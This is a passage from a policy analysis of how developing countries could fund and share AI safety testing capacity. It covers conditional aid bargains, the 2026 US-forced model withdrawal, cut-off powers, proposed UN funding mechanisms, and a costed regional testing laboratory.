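| Importer | No aid | −1 | 0 |
| Importer | Aid worth 2 | 1 | 0 |
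| Importer | No aid, but members restrict trade with outsiders | −1 | −10 |

The host's decision depends on whether it can get good chips without conditions. If it can, it needs more than $50 million or $100 million a year to join, and a programme for training evaluators would never offer that much. If it can't, it will join without aid. The holders therefore have to agree among themselves before they approach a host.

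The importer would join for $2 million. A trade threat would also work and cost the holders less, but it would push a poor country into spending money on a problem it did little to cause. The importer might also do only the minimum afterwards, and the reports and test data it could offer are useful only if its officials care about getting them right.

A single package would suit neither the host country nor the importer. Chip tracking would be pointless paperwork for the importer, and free training would not tempt the host. Under an arrangement like the small quantities protocol, both could sign the same agreement, but only hosts would take on the heavier duties.

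### The June 2026 withdrawal

All these sums depend on the holders delivering. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research group, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5.

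Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order setting up an officially voluntary system for overseeing frontier models. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The restriction on Anthropic was not an isolated case. By late June OpenAI was also limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

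The withdrawal alarmed close allies. Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France the following week, and Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described how the withdrawal had confirmed an existing fear. Macron called the American measure "strictly nationalist" and looked for an alternative, according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026). *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reported that the G7 suggested a "trusted partnership" for sharing frontier models. If France needed a special arrangement to be sure of access, Kenya, which is not in the G7, would need one even more.

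In the importer's case, suppose the $2 million of aid is hosted access to a model, and the country's health advice line depends on it. A sudden withdrawal would cost the country $12 million, made up of the lost access and $10 million for disruption and a rushed replacement. Joining is then worth $1 million minus $12 million times the yearly chance of a cut-off, so the country should refuse if it thinks that chance is above about 8 percent. With six months' notice, it could switch for, say, $2 million on top of the lost access, and would accept a chance of up to 25 percent. Promising notice would be a small concession for the holder unless it had a real emergency.

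Nuclear suppliers faced a similar doubt. Since 2019 the IAEA has owned a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. Eligible members can buy from it if a political dispute interrupts their normal supply. An AI version would need a model that runs on a neutral body's computers. The US government would probably not allow a frontier model to be held there, but an open-weight model could serve as a weaker substitute during a cut-off.

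A promise from a company isn't enough, since its home government can overrule it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the US administration finalised its framework in early August but didn't publish it, and raises the question of whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until outsiders know, an American company can't credibly promise a foreign testing institute access to a model before release. With pandemic vaccines, governments could sign agreements but companies owned the product, so an AI agreement would need signatures from both.

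The American government can reply that it must be able to act quickly when a model is dangerous, and a bargain that includes non-proliferation does depend on that power. But the government could use that power under agreed rules that require stated grounds, a time limit and exemptions for hospitals and testers.

### The buyer's power to cut off a model

At Bridgetown, Barbadian prime minister Mottley demanded an emergency cut-off power. That demand is compatible with the allies' complaint after June, because a country can want protection both from a model that does harm and from losing one that works.

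Companies have moved a little towards Mottley's position. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call in November and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA said that the call lacks enforcement power. The call opens by expressing a shared interest in AI that is safe and "widely available to all" (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Mottley would need to know who can use the shutdown mechanisms, because a switch that only the company controls would not give Barbados the power she asked for.

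Macron has called for making safety principles a condition of market access, which would give companies a commercial reason to comply. The threat of losing access works better for large markets than for small ones. If 5 percent of people paid $240 a year for an AI service, Barbados, with about 280,000 people, would bring in $3.4 million a year, and a company might leave rather than build a special shutdown system for it. The European Union's 450 million people would bring in $5.4 billion.

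Small countries can get around this by copying the conditions a large market sets, since the company has already paid to meet them. Trager and colleagues note that the EU's privacy law influenced company policies and government rules in at least 120 countries. But if small countries copied the EU, they would get rules that Europeans wrote for European problems. Barbados could add a test in its own creole, but it would have to persuade the company, or its neighbours, that the test was worth the effort.

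Suppliers can also fairly object that a government could use an emergency power to silence a chatbot that voters rely on for news, much as Uganda shut down the internet during its 2021 election. A sales contract could limit the power to defined harms, such as dangerous medical advice or an attack in progress, and require the government to publish its reasons within days.

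## Who would pay for AI safety capacity and who would run it

The power to cut off a model would help Barbados little without people who can tell when to use it. Those people need salaries, equipment and access to the models every year. By December 2026 the UN had proposed a fund for AI capacity, delegates at two large meetings had called for more investment, and China and the United States were each offering AI to developing countries on their own terms, but a health ministry that wanted money for testers still had almost nowhere to apply.

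### The proposed Global Fund

In September 2024 an advisory body that UN Secretary-General Guterres had set up recommended a global fund for AI. The General Assembly then asked him for voluntary funding options that would complement the UN's existing funds, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. The request therefore excluded compulsory dues like those that pay for IAEA inspections.

The United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), by Secretary-General António Guterres, proposes a fund that would start with $1–3 billion. It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that build frontier models. The money would be used to move a group of countries up from the bottom tier within two to four years. A steering committee of donors, recipients, UN agencies and others would run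 the fund, and independent panels would judge applications. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

Under the proposal, most of the money would come from governments and foundations, but large technology platforms could also donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $30 trillion in transactions at the lower rate and $6 trillion at the higher rate. The proposed precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. But governments imposed that charge by law, so it is weak evidence that companies would donate.

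Another option is to issue bonds like those that nearly doubled funding for Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in their first five years. Donor governments made binding pledges for 10 to 20 years ahead, and investors bought bonds backed by those pledges, so Gavi could spend the money early. This suits a vaccination drive better than a testing programme, which needs about as much money in its tenth year as in its first.

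In February 2026 Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). The comparison holds for a company with revenue above $300 billion. In July he promised to submit his recommendations for the fund "shortly" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In late November allAfrica still described the fund as his proposal and mentioned no pledges. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money.

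The target is ambitious compared with what other funds have raised. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, drew about $50 million in new pledges at the UN climate conference in November (Lee, 2026, *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million*). The Global Environment Facility, a much larger fund, had raised close to $4.4 billion in its ninth round by October (Global Environment Facility, *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature*). An AI fund would have to raise more than two-thirds of that amount on its first attempt.

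Voluntary funding can be reliable if each donor knows how much the others expect it to give. IAEA members know this because they agree on each member's share of the technical cooperation fund. At the IAEA's 2024 shares, the United States would be expected to give $750 million of a $3 billion AI fund and China $441 million. The UN proposal has no such shares, so a government can give nothing without missing a target.

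Much of the money may also go to things other than testing. The proposal's minimum for every country covers skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international cooperation, but doesn't list testing other people's AI systems separately. A finance minister with a grant to spend may well prefer a data centre to a team of evaluators, since a data centre can attract investors and evaluators mostly report problems. In more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN's Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, IT-Online reported. A fund that follows governments' priorities would need to reserve some money for testing.

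### What Geneva and Bridgetown produced

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance so that all governments could discuss civilian AI. Its first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Guterres said that 111 of the countries had never joined a discussion on AI. He must have meant discussions outside the General Assembly, which had adopted two AI resolutions unanimously in 2024.

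The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss cooperation and share lessons, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue has no money to give out and can't bind anyone. Its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, finished with an 18-page summary in September. The next session is in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and the new chairs will be expected to work towards common understandings, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The center, a research group at New York University, points out that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than what every member will accept.

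In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister asked for a trust fund to pay for poorer countries' delegates and researchers to take part, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. This would cost far less than a testing programme, and without it the countries that most need help would have little say in designing that help.

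On the day before the Dialogue, officials in Geneva also founded a UN-supported network of AI training centres. It has members from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Signatories include Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kenya, Senegal, Vietnam and the African Union. The members plan to develop shared courses and widen access to open computing and data. Fudan's own centre led the temporary secretariat, so this account comes from an organiser.

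More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, AI institutes and civil society attended the Bridgetown summit on 23 November (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Its Call to Action urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). Xinhua reported no sums for the investment or the GPU pools.

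Regional pools would meet a shortage of chips. Gill, the UN technology envoy, has said that researchers and developers in all 54 African countries have fewer than 1,000 GPUs between them. Trager and colleagues would let a single data centre hold more than that without a licence. But testing needs only a small part of a regional pool. If one trillion-parameter model takes eight top-end chips, 64 chips could run eight such models at once. Countries would still need to hire people to write the test questions and judge the answers.

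Guterres also asked at the summit for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply it. Xinhua reported that he wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, but allAfrica quoted him asking them only to "begin discussions". A year would be very fast, given that WHO's members have already missed one deadline for the annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

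| Initiative | Status in December 2026 | Money | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | Proposed | Target of $3 billion, no reported pledges | None |
| Global Dialogue | One session held, the next in May 2027 | None to distribute | None |
| UN-supported network of centres | Founded in July 2026 | Members' own resources | A cooperation framework among the centres |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Issued | Appeals for investment, no reported sums | None |
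| Risk-management framework | Requested | Would include support for countries | None until governments agree on a text |
| Network of national AI institutes | Running joint tests | Members pay for their own institutes | Voluntary |

The network of national institutes offers newcomers the most practical experience, because its members test real models together. Kenya, for example, took part in a joint test in ten languages. But the network can't pay for a new institute. At the network's first meeting, in 2024, the United States set aside $3.8 million for AI work in partner countries through USAID, its aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year. A government therefore has to find money for an institute before it can benefit much from the network. Participants in this year's summits generally agreed that the world also needs independent evaluators beyond the institutes,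 according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### The Chinese and American offers

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, most of them low- or middle-income (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Mills describes an emphasis on technology transfer and development but gives no budget, membership fee or list of duties, so it is impossible to say whether WAICO is a technology-sharing bargain or mainly a diplomatic club.

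Mills presents WAICO as a rival to the UN. China's position is more mixed, since a Chinese centre helped organise the UN-supported network. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report from a China-based conference body, recommends a system centred on the UN and also lists WAICO among China's contributions. China could use both, offering technology through WAICO and seeking votes for common rules at the UN.

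The American offer is commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and government agencies can support them with loans, guarantees and insurance. The order's stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

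The American government is much less keen on common rules. In September 2026 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A government with that view is unlikely to give $750 million to a UN fund. Even so, the two powers have reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents.

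Neither offer is mainly about testing. A country that buys its chips, cloud service and models as one package may also find them harder to test, because the seller controls most of what testers would need. Buyers could ask for access for their own evaluators as part of the deal, and they have the most leverage while two suppliers want the contract.

### How competing suppliers affect conditions

Suppose a country is choosing between two suppliers. The first offers more valuable technology but asks the country to guard model files, check customers and accept visits. The second asks for much less.

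| $ million a year | First supplier | Second supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the technology | 10 | 8 |
| Cost of the supplier's own conditions | 4 | 1 |
| Gain to the country | 6 | 7 |
| Gain if both suppliers set conditions costing 4 | 6 | 4 |

The country chooses the second supplier, though its technology is worse. The first supplier can win the contract back by cutting the cost of its conditions below $3 million, which weakens restraint, or by making its offer worth more than $11 million, which widens access. If the suppliers agree on the same conditions, they can compete only on what they offer.

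Much the same thing happened with nuclear exports in the 1970s. Brazil, which had not signed the NPT, wanted power reactors and the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium. The American government would not let its companies sell the sensitive technology. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply that technology and up to eight reactors, despite American protests. France had also agreed to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan. These sales came with IAEA inspections, so competition had not removed every condition, but the American refusal had little effect once another country was willing to sell.

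The main exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978, which required inspections of what they sold and restraint in selling the most sensitive plants. South Korea gave up its French plant in 1976, and France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978. The United States had pressed hard for both outcomes, so the guidelines don't fully explain them.

Later exports support the case for competition. Russia is lending Bangladesh about 90 percent of the cost of its first nuclear power station, at Rooppur, and has agreed to take back the used fuel. Bangladesh belongs to the NPT and accepts inspections of all its nuclear material. It would have struggled to pay for a reactor on commercial terms, and the Russian loan let it buy one without loosening the basic conditions. The common rules have gaps, though. China has built reactors in Pakistan, which never joined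 the NPT, and argued that it had promised the reactors before it joined the exporters' group in 2004.

AI suppliers have no such group. They would need one mainly for advanced chips and the strongest models, where a lenient supplier could undo everyone else's restrictions. There is little reason to attach conditions to teaching nurses how to write test questions, so courses in ordinary testing don't require one. Competition to provide these courses would be useful, except that several donors might each pay for incompatible tests. The UN's fund proposal warns of duplicated administration and competition between funds for the same reason. Common testing methods, which Guterres wants in his framework, would limit the waste.

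### What counts as the extra cost of testing

The ozone fund's method, which subtracts what a country would have spent anyway, works best when a factory replaces one product with another. Testing an AI system doesn't replace anything or save materials that could be subtracted, and it has no measure like kilograms of chemicals eliminated for comparing grants.

The extra cost of an international agreement can still be calculated. Suppose a small country's regulator would spend $100,000 a year checking AI products for its own reasons, and using common tests and reporting incidents under the agreement would raise the total to $400,000. The extra cost would be $300,000 a year. These figures are invented.

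| | Usual number of updates | Twice as many updates |
|---|---|---|
| Office and incident reporting | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Testing product versions at $10,000 each | $200,000 (20 versions) | $400,000 (40 versions) |
| Less what the country would have spent anyway | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Incremental cost per year | $300,000 | $500,000 |

Grants for AI testing have to recur because companies keep updating their products. The companies decide how often to do so, and neither the country nor the fund has much control over the bill. The ozone fund's renewable grants for national ozone offices are therefore a better model for AI testing than its one-off grants for factories. The UN plans to close the AI fund once the fund's goals are met, which would leave a new testing office without money just as its staff had become useful.

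Deducting what a country "would have spent anyway" also rewards waiting, because a government that had already hired testers would get less than one that had done nothing. A fund could fix each country's starting point at a date before the talks began, much as the ozone fund set cut-off dates for factories. Countries with no testing at all would then get the full cost, which is probably the simplest approach for the poorest ones.

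Who pays could also depend on who benefits. The Global Environment Facility pays the extra cost of measures that benefit the global environment and leaves countries to pay for local benefits. An AI incident report can warn regulators everywhere, while a test of a health chatbot in Jamaican Creole mostly protects Jamaicans. A fund that paid only for global benefits would therefore neglect the tests that poor countries need most. It might be better for donors to pay for all incident reporting and for a share of local testing that falls as a country gets richer.

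Companies could also pay. Drug regulators in many countries charge manufacturers for reviewing their products, and an AI regulator could charge $10,000 for each version it tests. Companies that update their models often would then pay for the extra testing. In a very small market, though, a company might leave or stop updating. Companies could also donate computing and model access, and the UN proposal suggests that they could provide services cheaply in return for access to new markets and talent. But a laboratory that depended on free access from a company would have a reason to test that company's products less strictly.

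### One laboratory for fifteen states

Small countries could save money by testing together. In an invented example, fifteen states could each run a testing unit for $3 million a year, or they could share a regional laboratory that costs $9 million a year and each keep a small national office for $0.4 million.

| $ million a year | Fifteen separate units | Regional laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Shared laboratory | 0 | 9 |
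| National units or offices | 15 × 3 = 45 | 15 × 0.4 = 6 |
| Total | 45 | 15 |
| Average per state | 3 | 1 |

The shared version costs a third as much as separate units. It would be cheaper even with only four states, at 10.6 (9 + 4 × 0.4) compared with 12 for four separate units. The laboratory could hold the computers and general tests, and negotiate with companies for all fifteen members. A company that ignored a request from Barbados might answer one from fifteen governments. The national offices would write local questions, collect incident reports and advise their own regulators.

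The $30 million saving is overstated, because few small states would spend $3 million on a unit of their own, and most would spend much less or nothing. Compared with no testing at all, the regional plan costs an extra $15 million a year, which someone has to fund. Donors would still save $30 million by funding the regional plan instead of fifteen separate units.

Members could also leave. If five of the fifteen did, the other ten would each pay $1.3 million instead of $1 million, which might persuade more to leave. Donors could reduce this risk by covering the laboratory's fixed cost for several years at a time. Members would also argue over whose products to test first. If the laboratory could handle 60 evaluations a year and used 30 for products sold throughout the region, each of the fifteen states would get two of its own.

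Caribbean governments already share part of the work of regulating medicines. The Caribbean Regulatory System, part of the region's public health agency, reviews drugs for states that would struggle to review them alone, and each government still decides what to allow on its market. An AI laboratory could work the same way. A government that disliked a test result could ignore it, but it would have to explain why to its voters and neighbours.

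Such a laboratory should begin with ordinary testing. Hazardous material would require guards, vetted staff and live monitoring, which the $9 million does not cover.

### Where to put the money

| Home for the fund | Who decides | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UN fund | Donors, UN agencies and recipients, in proportions still to be settled | Slow to start | Enough for ordinary tests |
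| Development bank | Mainly shareholders, by the size of their holdings | Existing staff and accounts, but long project preparation | Strong on money, little experience with hazardous models |
| Network of AI institutes | Member governments, most of them rich | Quick to organise tests, no fund to distribute | The most experience, with some recent failures |

A UN fund would be the easiest for developing countries to trust, but much depends on how many seats they get on its steering committee. The proposal would give recipients seats but doesn't specify how many. Recipients should try to get the ozone fund's equal seats and voting rule in writing before donors pledge, because donors will be less willing to share control once they have paid in. The main weakness of this option is slowness. The UN still has no fund more than two years after the advisory body recommended one.

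Development banks already have offices in the countries concerned and know how to pay and audit contractors. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have begun a joint AI programme in five countries, with a target of at least $1 billion. Voting power differs between banks. The United States has about 16 percent of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm, while African countries hold about 60 percent of the African Development Bank. But development banks mostly lend, and a testing office has no income to repay a loan, so poor countries would need grants for it.

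The institutes know the most about testing, and they can keep dangerous material from spreading better than a body with universal membership could. But a country outside their network has no vote there, and the members are the home governments of many of the companies being tested. AISI's loss of control over a test in July also shows that experience doesn't guarantee security.

No single institution combines balanced voting, speed and security, so it makes sense to divide the work. A board with equal seats for donors and recipients could set priorities, a development bank could handle the grants, and the institutes could train staff and keep responsibility for the hazardous tests. The ozone fund already separates decisions from delivery this way. Coordination would take some time, and the institutes would have to accept priorities they did not set.

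A first project would not have to wait for $3 billion. Running the hypothetical regional laboratory and all fifteen national offices for three years would cost $45 million, slightly less than the Adaptation Fund raised at one conference.
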